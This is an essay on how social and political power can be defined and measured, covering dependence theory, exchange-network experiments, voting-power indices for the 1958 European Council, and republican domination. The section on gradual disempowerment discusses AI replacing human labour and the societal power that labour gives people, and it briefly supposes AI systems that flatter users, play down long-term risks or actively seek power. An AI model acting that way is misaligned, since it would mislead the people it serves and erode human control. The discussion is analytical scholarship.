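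Hayward also notes that local officials have to compete with neighbouring towns for businesses that can move. As long as each city made its own smoke rules, any city with a large mill had a reason to regulate it lightly, whoever ran the mill. We can miss this about Gary if we focus on U.S. Steel.

Abizadeh's account can't settle this disagreement. It shows that a holder can have power without intending or doing anything, but it still requires that there be things the holder might favour. A zoning law doesn't favour anything, so it can't pass the welcome test. This requirement follows from Abizadeh's starting point, the power of intentional agents, understood as the capacity to obtain what one might want. Abizadeh calls the power of social structures themselves "structure power" and sets it aside without denying that it exists or matters. Gilabert also limits the definition to what agents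 can voluntarily determine, and distinguishes this from other powers, such as the power of water to dissolve sugar.

So the argument shows only that this concept of power needs an agent; other concepts may not. Which concept to use depends on the purpose. A court that wants to fine someone for Gary's air pollution has to identify who held the power, and U.S. Steel is the obvious candidate. A legislature deciding whether cities should make their own smoke rules can examine the effects of local control without identifying a holder.

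## Exchange networks and gradual disempowerment: power as others' dependence

East Chicago, with its several steel companies, would have lost less than Gary if one had left. The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, explained power by differences of this kind. He argued that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A:

*P<sub>AB</sub>* = *D<sub>BA</sub>*

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants what A controls and falls as B finds other ways to get it. Emerson did not specify how these two factors combine and left that to be determined by experiments. He defined A's power as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. This power is visible only when A demands something that B doesn't want to do, but A has it the rest of the time too, so U.S. Steel can be powerful even when it is silent.

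Emerson concluded that power is "a property of the social relation", because one person often dominates a second while giving way to a third. He thought that calling someone powerful is empty unless we add over whom, so his colleagues were making a mistake when they asked who the powerful people in a town were and then ranked them. His general theory leaves out skills and wealth, because wealth that matters in one relation may be useless in another.

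### One mill, then two

Suppose a baker sells €1,000 worth of bread a week and has only one cost, €200 for flour from the only mill in the area. Without flour the baker would earn nothing, so losing the mill would cost the baker €800 a week. The mill's owner can therefore get the baker to do anything that costs the baker less than that. Emerson doesn't limit power to one kind of demand, so the owner could raise the price of flour or insist that the baker hire the owner's nephew.

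Then a second mill opens in the next town, selling the same flour at the same price and charging €50 a week for delivery. Losing the first mill would now cost the baker only €50, so the owner's power over the baker has fallen from €800 to €50. The owner still has the same building, grain and money in the bank, so an official who counted these would see no change.

The owner also depends on the baker. The owner could lose the whole business if the baker is the only customer and leaves, but would lose almost nothing if other customers would buy the baker's share of the flour. Emerson calls the difference between the two parties' power the power advantage. It can be zero even when both have a great deal of power over each other. Emerson contrasts the murderers Loeb and Leopold, who depended deeply on each other, with a pair of casual friends.

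Measuring the mill owner's power this way requires knowing about the baker and everyone else who sells flour, but not what the owner wants or how clever the owner is. A competition authority could find out the number of suppliers, their prices and the cost of switching. The baker's wishes matter just as much but are harder to observe. If the baker would be equally happy in an office job that paid €700 a week, losing the only mill would cost the baker €100 instead of €800, and the owner would lose most of that power even if no second mill opened.

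### Getting out of dependence

Emerson thought unequal relations tend to change, and he illustrated this with two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with and so take turns choosing the game. A third child, C, moves in and befriends A but not B. A now has an alternative and B doesn't, so B starts saying yes to A more often.

B can restore the balance in four ways. B can lose interest in playing, find other playmates, or make A value the friendship more, for example by admiring A. B can also join with C so that they deal with A together. Emerson saw Marx's call to the workers of the world as an appeal for this last solution, and Gilabert's worker who gains bargaining power inside a union has used it.

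Joining together also changes who holds the power. Emerson allows an actor to be a person or a group, and he treats two people as one actor when they unite in dealing with a third. The mill owners could unite by agreeing to refuse any baker who turned either of them down. The baker would then be back to losing €800, although neither mill would have changed. A regulator who assessed the owners one at a time would miss this power unless they found the agreement.

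Losing interest is a more troubling way to become less dependent. Someone who has given up hoping for a better life wants less from those who could provide it, so by Emerson's equation they have less power over that person. Lukes would suspect that their power had become more effective. Emerson distinguishes giving up a goal from what he calls cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its values so that obeying hurts less, but the imbalance remains. However, he uses the low aspirations of oppressed groups as an example of both, and the two would look much the same to an outside observer, who would see people who no longer complain.

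### A central position that was not the strongest

The playmates show that a relation between two people depends on their relations with others. Karen Cook, Emerson, Mary Gillmore and Toshio Yamagishi studied this in the laboratory and in computer simulations in 1983. Many researchers assumed that the most central person in a network had the most power. One of the networks had five people in three kinds of position:

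F – E – D – E – F

*Power and Centrality* (Bonacich, 1987) describes the rules. Two linked people could divide 24 points if they agreed on a split, and each person could make only one deal per round. Links between F positions were worth only 8 points.

D is in the middle, but E did best. These are E's average profits per deal, where an even split would give each side 12:

| Network | E's profit from a deal with D | E's profit from a deal with F |
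|---|---|---|
| 5 people, experiment | 13.97 | 15.43 |
| 5 people, simulation | 16.96 | 17.94 |
| 7 people, simulation | 15.21 | 16.97 |
| 10 people, simulation | 18.60 | 19.22 |
| 13 people, simulation | 19.34 | 20.00 |

The reason is that every 24-point deal in the five-person network needs an E, and there are only two of them. One of D and the two Fs therefore always misses out, while an E never has to. D has two possible partners, but each of them also has an F willing to deal instead.

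The 8-point links probably explain why E's profit in the largest network stops at 20. An F who can expect about half of such a deal has no reason to accept fewer than 4 of the 24 points.

### Bonacich's formula

Phillip Bonacich wanted a measure that would handle both this kind of network and networks in which being central does help. His score for person *i* is

*c<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> (*α* + *β c<sub>j</sub>*) *R<sub>ij</sub>*

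Here *R<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 if *i* and *j* are linked and 0 if they aren't. Each person receives a fixed amount *α* for every neighbour, plus *β* times that neighbour's score. The value of *α* only sets the scale, and Bonacich chooses it so that the squares of the scores add up to the number of people.

When *β* is zero, the formula just counts neighbours. A positive *β* suits a network that passes on information, because a well-informed neighbour is useful. A negative *β* means strong neighbours lower a person's score. This suits bargaining in which a deal with one person rules out a deal with another, because the best partner is then someone who has no one else to deal with.

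For the five-person network, with *β* = −0.3 and *α* temporarily set to 1, the formula gives three equations:

F = 1 − 0.3E

D = 2(1 − 0.3E)

E = 2 − 0.3(D + F)

Their solution is E ≈ 1.51, D ≈ 1.10 and F ≈ 0.55. After rescaling, these become the third row of the following table, and the other rows come from the same calculation with different values of *β*:

| *β* | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
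| 0.3 | 1.26 | 1.14 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| −0.3 | 0.97 | 1.34 | 0.49 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 1.58 | 0 |

With *β* at −0.3, Bonacich's measure ranks the positions E, D, F from most to least powerful, as in the experiment. Cook and colleagues had expected D and F to be equally weak against E, but E earned a little less from D than from F in all the networks, so D must have had slightly more power than F.

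The measure does less well in the seven-person network, where D has links to three Es and each E has its own F. D, E and F score in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1 whatever the value of *β*, so D comes first even though E earned more. Bonacich fixed this with a change he admits is ad hoc, which lets the Fs add to the Es' scores but not the reverse. With this change, E overtakes D once *β* falls to −0.4.

Choosing *β* means judging how the people in a network affect one another, and the choice can reverse a ranking. *Choosing the 'β' Parameter When Using the Bonacich Power Measure* (Rodan, 2020) reports that the choice hardly matters in dense networks with few people who have only one link, but matters much more in sparse networks. A line of five people is as sparse as a connected network of that size can be.

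The same problem arises outside the laboratory. In a study of American railroads around 1900, Roy and Bonacich found that the companies most central in the network of shared directors were not especially important, because power lay in separate groups of firms. A regulator who ranked AI companies by their number of partners could likewise mistake connections for power. Bonacich also warns that his measure ignores the value of what each party offers, so it can mislead badly unless the parties are alike in other respects.

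### How much of the power belongs to the position?

The experimenters assigned participants to positions, so E's advantage can't be due to better negotiators choosing E. Someone who moved from D to E could expect to earn more without learning anything. This is good evidence for Emerson's claim that power doesn't reside in a person's traits.

But a position is defined partly by the rules of exchange. If each E could deal with both neighbours in the same round, D would no longer have to compete with the Fs. The experiment also gave everyone the same goal, earning points, so it tested how power depends on people's alternatives but not on how much they want what others control, which is the other half of Emerson's definition. An F who didn't care about points could have refused every offer.

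People also differed from the simulated traders. In the five-person network, an E took 15.43 points from an F on average, while the simulated E took 17.94. Later experiments studied what might limit people's use of power, and Neuhofer's *Social Exchange Networks* reviews a group of them on emotions, cohesion and reciprocity. *Network structure and emotion in exchange relations* reports an experiment in which central people exploited peripheral ones less when everyone shared a group identity. *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* compares bargaining over binding agreements with exchange without them. The researchers predicted that people would use their power less when there were no binding agreements, and the results supported some of their specific predictions.

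These findings fit Emerson's definition if we treat profits as evidence of power that people used. The position determines how much an E could demand, but the person in it may demand less. The accounts show only what that person obtained, while a threshold meant to prevent harm should be based on how much they could demand.

### AI developers, chips and clouds

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied similar reasoning to organisations in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). They held that one organisation depends on another under three conditions. The first organisation must need a resource, either because it uses a lot of it or can't function without it. The second must have discretion over who gets the resource and how they use it. There must also be few other sources.

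AI developers clearly meet the first condition, since they cannot train or run their models without chips and data centres. The second holds only partly, because a chip company can choose among its customers but a government can forbid it from selling to some of them.

The third condition can change quickly. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. Less than a week later, OpenAI announced a $38 billion agreement with Amazon. Like the baker who found a second mill, OpenAI now had another supplier. But Amazon would provide the capacity on Nvidia chips, so the agreement made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft and no less dependent on Nvidia. To reduce its dependence on Nvidia, OpenAI needed other chip suppliers, and it had signed agreements with AMD and Broadcom earlier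 in October. Anthropic was already using chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia.

The supplier also depends on the customer. A company that has built data centres for a $250 billion order will be in serious trouble if the customer can't pay, so the order gave OpenAI some power over Microsoft as well. A rule based on how much computing power a developer uses would not account for dependence in either direction.

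### When a government finds another supplier

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in effect makes a dependence argument about whole societies. Governments need people to work and pay taxes, and companies need them as workers. This gives people some power over both, even without a law that grants it. If AI systems do most of the work better and more cheaply, governments and companies will need people less and have less reason to look after them.

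The population is like the first mill in the earlier example, and AI is like the second. Suppose a government gets 70% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike would soon force it to negotiate. If AI takes over most jobs and wage taxes fall to 10% of revenue, the same strike does far less damage, even if the strikers are just as numerous, skilled and determined as before.

Nobody has to intend this, since each company replaces workers because its competitors are doing so, and the government taxes whatever is growing. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar changes in culture, as AI produces more of what people read and watch, and in politics, as AI takes over administration. They think these changes would reinforce one another until people could no longer reverse them. Building AI systems that do what their designers intend would not be enough to prevent this.

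Dahl's formula is of little use here because there is no single act to compare with its absence. Abizadeh's welcome test requires an agent who would favour the outcome, and there may not be one. The dependence definition lets us say that people have lost power over their government without first identifying who gained it.

The nearest existing examples are rentier states, which live on income from resources such as oil. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI, relies on this comparison and says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have used oil money to pay for public jobs and services. They are better evidence that a government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes may still treat them generously, though the citizens have little means of insisting on it. Barry would call these citizens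 lucky rather than powerful. Norway was already a democracy with strong institutions when it found oil, and its example shows that resource income alone doesn't determine how much power citizens have over their government.

### Shares, votes and strikes

In his rough notes *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson doubts that everyone would lose power. Wages might disappear, but some people would still own companies and land, and they could have AI invest for them. If AI systems owned nothing, all income would go to human owners, and governments could tax any money AI systems did earn. Davidson therefore expects power to concentrate among a few owners, executives and officials. He guesses that extreme concentration of power and a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI are each ten times as likely as the disempowerment of all humans in a world that has solved the technical problem of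 making AI do what people intend.

This is a strong objection to the claim about everyone, but it hardly applies to people who own nothing. Even owners would be more exposed than they are now. Shares already depend on a state to enforce property rights, but people who lose their savings today can usually earn a wage. In an economy without jobs, owners would not have that alternative, so by Emerson's definition they would depend more on the state even if they were richer.

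Davidson also asks how the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies could lose power when they could ask truthful AI systems what was coming and agree to prevent it. Supporters of the disempowerment argument answer that rivals often fail to agree on how to share the gains from cooperation, and that a leader might accept a century of wealth in exchange for letting AI take over afterwards. Davidson sketches a scenario that he finds more convincing than he had expected, with about twenty leading AI companies and several competing blocs of countries, in which people come to prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down the long-term risks. He still considers it much less worrying than AI that actively seeks power.

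Voting is a more direct source of dependence. Politicians need votes to stay in office, and AI can't supply them as long as only people can vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, makes this reply to the worry about disempowerment. Voters could, for example, keep AI out of critical sectors or allow AI-run companies to grow only if they had a record of being trustworthy.

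That works if officials continue to carry out what voters decide in elections. The British government does much in the King's name without asking what he wants, and voters might end up in a similar position if AI systems wrote, interpreted and carried out the laws. The comparison is imperfect because British kings did not lose their power through unnoticed drift. Charles I lost his while openly fighting Parliament, and was then executed.

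Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes the problem worse, and describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He argues that people who expect to lose their jobs or influence will organise, and that their reactions could slow or reverse the adoption of AI. We would also expect this from Emerson's theory, since the weaker side in an unequal relation has a reason to form a coalition.

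The coalition's success depends on what it can withhold. A union is strong because an employer who could replace one worker can't replace all of them at once. If AI can replace all of them, joining together doesn't help much. Workers could still block roads or refuse to obey the law, and a government depends on its people not doing so. But that power would also shrink if AI systems could do the work of the police.

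This makes timing important. Davidson suggests leaving much of the problem until later, because a gradual change gives people time to understand it and better AI to help them respond. *Position*, by contrast, calls for tax legislation before governments lose their reason to pass it. On the dependence account, the case for acting early is more persuasive, because people would be losing their ability to force a government to respond while they waited.

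A statistics office could track part of the change by publishing the share of public revenue that comes from wages. This share would be easy to measure without knowing anyone's goals or plans. But it describes a whole country, and it could fall from 70% to 10% without any one company crossing a threshold set for individual companies.

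## Votes in the 1958 European Council of Ministers: the power of a seat

Measuring how much a government depends on its people's wages requires studying a whole economy. The power of a committee seat is easier to work out, because committees usually have written rules for combining votes. The standard example is the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, on which each of the six founding countries had one member. From 1958 the *Treaty establishing the European Economic Community* gave 4 votes each to France, Germany and Italy, 2 each to Belgium and the Netherlands, and 1 to Luxembourg. Where the treaty called for a weighted majority, a proposal from the Commission, the Community's executive body, needed 12 of these 17 votes.

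### Fourteen winning coalitions

A coalition here is a set of members who all vote yes. Each of the six can be in it or out of it, so there are 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 possible coalitions, including the empty one. Seven coalitions without Luxembourg have at least 12 votes, and each still wins if Luxembourg joins, which makes 14:

| Coalition, with or without Luxembourg | Votes without Luxembourg | Members it can't win without |
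|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy | 12 | all three |
| France, Germany, Italy, Belgium | 14 | France, Germany, Italy |
| France, Germany, Italy, Netherlands | 14 | France, Germany, Italy |
| France, Germany, Italy, Belgium, Netherlands | 16 | none |
| France, Germany, Belgium, Netherlands | 12 | all four |
| France, Italy, Belgium, Netherlands | 12 | all four |
| Germany, Italy, Belgium, Netherlands | 12 | all four |

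A member has a swing in a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without that member. France appears five times in the last column and each row covers two coalitions, so France has 10 swings, as do Germany and Italy. Belgium and the Netherlands have 6 each and Luxembourg has none, for a total of 42. The normalised Banzhaf share, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, is a member's swings divided by this total. It is 10/42 = 5/21 for each large country and 6/42 = 3/21 each for Belgium and the Netherlands.

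Luxembourg could never change a result because every other member had an even number of votes. If the others cast 12 or more yes votes, the proposal passed without Luxembourg. If they cast 10 or fewer, Luxembourg could bring the total to 11 at most.

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik had proposed a different count in 1954. Members join a coalition one at a time, in random order, and whoever brings it to 12 votes or more gets the credit. Luxembourg never does, so we can leave it out and count the 120 possible orders of the other five. Belgium gets the credit only if the Netherlands and exactly two large countries have joined before it. There are 3 ways to choose those two countries and 6 orders in which the three earlier members can join, which gives 18 orders out of 120, or 3/20. The Netherlands also gets 3/20, and the three large countries split the remaining 14/20 equally.

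| | Share of votes | Banzhaf share | Shapley-Shubik share |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy (each) | 23.5% | 5/21 = 23.8% | 7/30 = 23.3% |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 11.8% | 3/21 = 14.3% | 3/20 = 15.0% |
| Luxembourg | 5.9% | 0 | 0 |

Votes are what Morriss would call a vehicle of power, and the same number of votes can give very different amounts of power. If the Council had needed 13 votes instead of 12, Luxembourg and Belgium would have had 4 swings each, and so equal power. In a company where two shareholders each have 49% of the votes and a third has 2%, any two make a majority, so all three also have equal power. A rule that required only shareholders with 5% or more to register would miss the third.

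### What Luxembourg could still do

Luxembourg's zero applies only to a yes-or-no vote on a Commission proposal. When the Council acted without a proposal, the treaty required the 12 votes to come from at least four members. The three large countries then needed a partner, and Luxembourg had one swing out of 42. These cases were less common because, according to CVCE (2006), a research centre on European integration, in most matters the Council could act only on a Commission proposal. But changing a proposal required a unanimous vote, so Luxembourg could block any amendment.

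*Spanning the River*, an account of the crisis over the change to majority voting, explains that the treaty also postponed this change for vital matters such as grain prices until January 1966. The crisis ended that month with the Luxembourg Accords, which in the view of Koenig and Braeuninger (1998) gave every member a veto until the mid-1980s. Calculating Luxembourg's power from the treaty alone would have given zero, even though the country could in practice stop a decision.

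### Shares of power and amounts of power

In 1965, Banzhaf counted swings without assuming anything about how likely each coalition was. Felsenthal and Machover (2004) point out in *Voting Power Measurement* that this left him with no reason to count every coalition equally. By 1968 he was treating all combinations of votes as equally likely, as if each member tossed a coin. The other five members can vote in 32 ways, and France decides the result in 10 of them, so its absolute power is 10/32, or about 31%, compared with 19% for Belgium.

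The British geneticist Lionel Penrose had invented essentially this measure in 1946, but few people noticed. He also saw that if every member votes by tossing a coin, a member's probability of getting the result it voted for is one half plus half its absolute power. That probability is about 66% for France and 50% for Luxembourg, which gets the result it voted for only by luck.

A member's share of power can fall even as its amount of power rises. Felsenthal and Machover describe a body whose seven members have 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 votes and need 11 to win. If the largest member takes over the vote of one of the smallest, its absolute power rises from 33/64 to 34/64. But some of the other members also gain power, and the largest member's Banzhaf share falls from 47.8% to 47.2%. If a threshold were based on shares, a holder could fall further below it by taking over someone else's vote.

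The sociologist James Coleman argued in 1971 that the Shapley-Shubik measure suits a group dividing up a prize, whereas the usual question in a legislature is whether it will act at all. He defined a body's power to act as the share of possible coalitions that win. For the Council this is 14/64, or 22%. In the next table, the weights are those of 1958 and the number of votes needed varies.

| Votes needed | Winning coalitions | Power to act | Banzhaf share of each large country | Banzhaf share of Belgium and of the Netherlands |
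|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 | 41% | 25.9% | 11.1% |
| 12 | 14 | 22% | 23.8% | 14.3% |
| 14 | 6 | 9% | 27.3% | 9.1% |

Luxembourg has no power in any of the three rows. A Council that needed 14 votes would have less than a quarter as much power to act as one that needed 10, although no member's share of power would differ by much more than 2 percentage points. If all six members had one vote each, the shares would not reflect such a difference, since each member would have a sixth under both simple majority and unanimity.

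Coleman also separated the power to prevent action from the power to initiate it. The power to prevent is the fraction of winning coalitions that would lose without the member, and the power to initiate is the fraction of losing coalitions that would win with it. Raising the quota from 10 votes to 14 increases France's power to prevent from 54% to 100% and cuts its power to initiate from 37% to 10%. Anyone setting a threshold would have to decide which power worried them. A holder who can block any action but initiate very little is a problem for a government that needs to act quickly, but much less of a problem for people who fear a takeover.

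### Able but unwilling

These calculations used no information about what the six governments wanted. Critics of the indices, notably the political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis, think the indices should take these preferences into account. Some coalitions will never form because their members disagree too much, and it may be foolish for a member to use a swing it has.

Braham and Holler replied in 2005 that this is a mistake about what power is. They argue that if power is the ability to affect an outcome, a measure of someone's power must leave out what that person wants. They call this their "core theorem", though they admit it is not a theorem in the formal sense. They therefore place power in the game form alone and count Robinson Crusoe as able to watch the opera. They compare their opponents to Bruno, a boy in a Lewis Carroll novel who can learn more if he likes but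 can't if he doesn't. They also borrow Thomas Hobbes's example of a good general, who commands a high price in wartime and a low one in peacetime but keeps the ability to wage war in both.

This seems right about Bruno and the general. It is less clear in an example that both sides discuss, in which a federal government needs the approval of at least one of two provinces to pass a law. The absolute Banzhaf measure is 3/4 for the government and 1/4 for each province. Stefan Napel and Mika Widgrén, the economists whom Braham and Holler were criticising, had argued that the provinces have practically no power, because either would accept an offer of almost nothing for its approval, knowing that the government could otherwise go to its neighbour. Braham and Holler answer that a province that accepts a bad offer is still able to refuse it. They add that the province might get a better offer if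 it doesn't know whether its neighbour has already refused and the government realises this.

But suppose a province is too proud to accept the government's offer. The law will still pass if its neighbour accepts. The province's weakness depends mainly on its neighbour's preferences and little on its own, just as the mill owner lost power over the baker when a second mill opened.

Braham and Holler say in a footnote that they are not considering whether a measure of someone's power should include other players' preferences. This is a large omission, because the claim that power lies in the game form alone excludes every player's preferences, while their argument excludes only the holder's.

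### What other people want and expect

Napel and Widgrén (2005) focus on this gap in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*. They start with all the outcomes that the rules allow, then remove those that would require other people to do things they won't do. The holder has power only over the outcomes that remain.

One of their examples is a first date in a restaurant. Whether the man can choose to continue the evening over another glass of wine at someone's apartment depends on whether the woman would like that and what she expects him to do there. She bases this expectation partly on what he seems to want. Similarly, how much the Libyan dictator Muammar Gaddafi could buy with his oil money depended on what foreign governments thought he would do with imported chemicals and machine parts.

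Napel and Widgrén correctly conclude that even the holder's own preferences affect the holder's power, but in these examples they do so only through what other people believe about them. If foreign governments had wrongly thought that Gaddafi wanted chemical weapons, they would still have refused to sell him the chemicals. If he had wanted the weapons but successfully hidden it, he could have bought the chemicals. An investigator would therefore need to know what the sellers believed and how they would respond, and could learn much of this without knowing what Gaddafi actually wanted.

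They also object to the comparison between power and solubility. Some salts dissolve more easily than others, and both plutonium and the radioactive xenon that hospitals use in lung scans can cause cancer, but plutonium is far more dangerous. Measuring power likewise requires deciding how much weight to give each situation in which a holder could make a difference. Banzhaf's measure does this by giving every combination of votes the same weight, which is reasonable for someone designing a constitution, who can't know what future governments will want, but poorly describes a Council in which two members nearly always agree.

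The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Napel and Widgrén accept that power isn't the satisfaction a holder gets from an outcome. They also accept that the holder's preferences can be left out when those preferences have virtually no effect on what others do, as in a general election where the parties have already published their platforms.

### Locked doors and strong aversions

Braham and Holler accept that a phobia can remove an option, but not that a dislike can. Napel and Widgrén consider two people who never take the lift when there are stairs, one because of claustrophobia and the other for the exercise. On Braham and Holler's account, only the second is able to take the lift. But aversions vary continuously in strength, with no sharp line between a strong aversion and a phobia.

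Even physical limits may come from earlier choices. Napel and Widgrén imagine two equally good ice hockey players. One is tired on Saturdays because he goes to a bar with his friends on Fridays. The other can't concentrate on Wednesdays, after an afternoon with his unruly children. Their coach knows this and gives each less time on the ice on his bad day. On a given Saturday the first player is less able to win the match, but over a season this is partly a result of what he likes doing.

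Napel and Widgrén also quote David Hume, who wrote that he felt as safe from an armed enemy who feared the magistrate as from one in chains. They add that a prisoner might escape. They propose giving impossible options a weight of zero and weighting the others by what the holder would plausibly want and rationally do.

They are right that there is no sharp line, but the difference can still matter, as it does between short and tall people. Hume may be equally safe from both enemies today, but if the magistrate leaves town, the man with the sword can attack immediately and the man in chains can't. Weights based on what each man is likely to do now would hide this difference, and would also leave Ben with no power to enter the archive. It seems better to count what a holder could do after a change of mind, and to accept that some cases will be hard to classify.

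Braham and Holler (2005) published a rejoinder, *Power and Preferences Again*, in the same journal, but the dispute went on for years afterwards.

### Power as sensitivity

Napel and Widgrén (2003), in *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis*, had already proposed measuring power by comparing the actual outcome with a "shadow outcome". The shadow outcome is what would have happened if the holder had acted differently or wanted something else. The bigger the difference, the more power the holder has. In a yes-or-no vote the difference is either 0 or 1, and its average when every member votes by coin toss is Banzhaf's absolute measure. A different assumption about the voting probabilities gives the Shapley-Shubik index.

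When there are many possible outcomes, a person's power on this measure can depend on what they want. Suppose Ana and two colleagues decide by majority vote what fraction of a budget to spend on repairs, and each prefers results closer to their own ideal. The middle ideal will win. If the colleagues want 0.4 and 0.6 and Ana wants 0.5, the result is 0.5. A small change in what she wants moves the result by the same amount, so her power is 1. If she wants 0.9, the result is 0.6, and a small change in what she wants makes no difference, so her power is 0.

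Braham and Holler's complaint applies to this version. Ana has the same vote and the same colleagues in both cases, and when she wants 0.9 she could still get 0.5 by voting as if she wanted 0.5. In a footnote, Napel and Widgrén mention another version that avoids this problem. It measures power as the difference between the highest and lowest outcomes the holder could bring about while everyone else acts as before. Ana can get anything from 0.4 to 0.6, so her power is 0.2 whatever she wants. If her colleagues wanted 0.1 and 0.9, her power would be 0.8. The better arguments on each side support leaving out the holder's preferences and keeping other people's, as this version does.

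Sensitivity can also capture the power to make proposals, which a count of swings in the Council leaves out. Napel and Widgrén describe an agenda setter who makes a single offer between 0 and 1 to five voters. If fewer than four accept, the outcome stays at 0. A voter whose ideal is 0.3 will accept anything up to 0.6, because 0.6 is no further from 0.3 than 0 is. The setter needs four votes, so the voter with the second-lowest ideal limits how high the offer can go. If that ideal is 0.3 and the setter wants 0.8, the setter will offer 0.6. If the voter's ideal rose to 0.31, the offer would rise to 0.62, so this voter has a power of 2 and the setter has none. But if the setter wanted only 0.5, they would get it, and the setter would have a power of 1 and the voter none.

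Napel and Widgrén average over all possible ideals, treating every point between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This gives the setter a power of 0.625 and each voter a power of 0.15. Calculating the average doesn't require knowing what the setter or the voters want, but somebody still has to decide how likely each ideal is. A company that disliked its score could reasonably ask why its regulator chose those probabilities.

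### Success and the little brother

Bernard Steunenberg and colleagues proposed a different index in 1999. It measures how close outcomes are, on average, to what a player wants, and compares this with the result for a bystander who has no say. Napel and Widgrén object with an example about a group of boys who vote on what to do each afternoon. Their leader makes the proposals. His little brother, who has similar tastes, can come along but not vote. The little brother therefore tends to like the group's choices more than the boys who vote do, and the index would rank him above them.

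This is a convincing objection to calling the index a measure of power. Schmidtchen and Steunenberg (2011), in *On the Possibility of a Preference-based Power Index*, defend the index by arguing that power has no single correct definition and that the choice of definition should depend on its purpose. In one example, three legislators vote in turn on a pay rise that they all want, but each would rather let the others vote for it because it will annoy voters. The first votes against it, which forces the other two to vote in favour. A count of swings gives all three the same power, although the first clearly has the best position.

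The example shows that the order of voting matters, but the order is part of the game form, so Braham and Holler can take it into account. Here, too, what the game form lacks is other people's preferences. Braham and Holler can't infer from the rules that the other two want the rise badly enough to vote for it, and if the other two didn't, going first would be no advantage.

Schmidtchen and Steunenberg point out that the Council's measured power depends on whether the Council or each of its members counts as the holder. Under a procedure the Community used for some laws, the Commission made a proposal that any Council member could veto. With five Council members, the standard indices give each of the six participants 1/6. Adding up the members' scores gives the Council 5/6 and the Commission 1/6, even though neither body can pass a law without the other. If we treat the Council as a single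 holder, each body has 1/2.

The 1958 weights are just as sensitive to this choice. If France, Germany and Italy had agreed always to vote together, their 12 votes would have been enough to pass any Commission proposal, and Belgium and the Netherlands would have had no more power over the result than Luxembourg. A calculation based on the treaty would still have given Belgium and the Netherlands 3/21 each.

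## The master who never interferes: domination and possible coalitions

Suppose a slave has a kindly master who never gives him orders or punishes him. The slave lives as he likes, but only because the master lets him. The political philosopher Philip Pettit calls this domination in *Domination and Subordination* (2026). One agent dominates another if it has the power to interfere at will in the other's choices, even if it never does. Interfering can mean removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, lying about it or credibly threatening any of these.

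Milder cases are common. An employer who could fire workers for their political opinions may let them speak freely at election time, but they do so with the employer's permission.

### Changing the master's mind

We can test whether the master dominates the slave by imagining that the master's preferences change. If he turned against the slave tomorrow, nothing would stop him from locking the slave up. A free person's neighbour might turn hostile too, but the police would step in. According to Lovett and Pettit's *Preserving Republican Freedom* (2019), people are free only if their protection holds however the other party's preferences vary. The test therefore depends on the master's options and on outside checks, but not on his actual goals. Braham and Holler similarly left out Robinson Crusoe's dislike of Wagner.

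The checks have to come from outside because goodwill can change. Suppose Ana gives Ben the key to her drinks cabinet and tells him to return it only at 24 hours' notice. If he refuses her a drink tonight, he interferes with her choice but doesn't dominate her, because he is following her instructions. If he kept the key whenever he thought she had drunk enough, he would dominate her, however kind his reasons. Simpson (2017) uses a similar case in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* to explain the theory he goes on to attack.

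One fact about the master's mind does matter, namely whether he knows he can interfere. Pettit holds that someone who doesn't know he has the means to interfere does not yet have the power to interfere. The slave, by contrast, needn't know he has a master, and might find out only years later that somebody had owned him.

No outside check works against every possible wish, so the test needs to limit which wishes count. *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action* (Ingham and Lovett 2019) sets a limit using a simple game. A gains *v* if B doesn't do something and loses *c* by stopping B, so A steps in if *v* is greater than *c*. For a slave owner who only has to cross a hot lawn and speak to his foreman, *c* is tiny. For someone who would go to prison for locking up a flatmate, *c* is huge, but we can imagine a person deranged enough to accept prison. If we counted that possibility,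 nearly everyone would dominate the people they live with.

Ingham and Lovett ignore a wish A might have if nobody would act differently once it became common knowledge that A doesn't have it. (Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.) Flatmates already behave as if neither would go to prison to keep the other indoors, so we can ignore that wish. But suppose a husband has the legal right to forbid his wife to work, and she is certain that he never would. Employers who don't know this won't try to recruit her, so she has less reason to train for a job. People would act differently if it were common knowledge that he wouldn't stop her, so his power counts as domination.

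This is a sensible limit, but it makes domination depend on what third parties believe. A regulator could learn from laws and contracts what a company is able to do and who could stop it. To apply the full test, the regulator would also have to find out how customers, rivals and employees behave because of what the company might do. The company's promise to behave well would not count as a check if the company could withdraw it at will.

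### Five neighbours

Ana and Ben share their building with Carla, Dan and Eva. Suppose any three of the five could overpower a fourth, even if the fifth tried to defend the fourth. No single neighbour or pair could overpower Ana, but any three of her four neighbours could, which makes four possible trios. The same is true of everyone else in the building, so there are 20 ways for a trio to overpower somebody.

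All five are decent people who would never do this. But their decency can't make Ana free, because the master's decency didn't make the slave free. If three people who could combine count as a holder of power, they dominate her, and everyone who lives among other people is dominated in the same way.

The neighbours could hire a guard strong enough to stop any three of them. The guard would then dominate all five, unless enough of them could join forces to control him. But if they could do that, they could also join forces against Ana.

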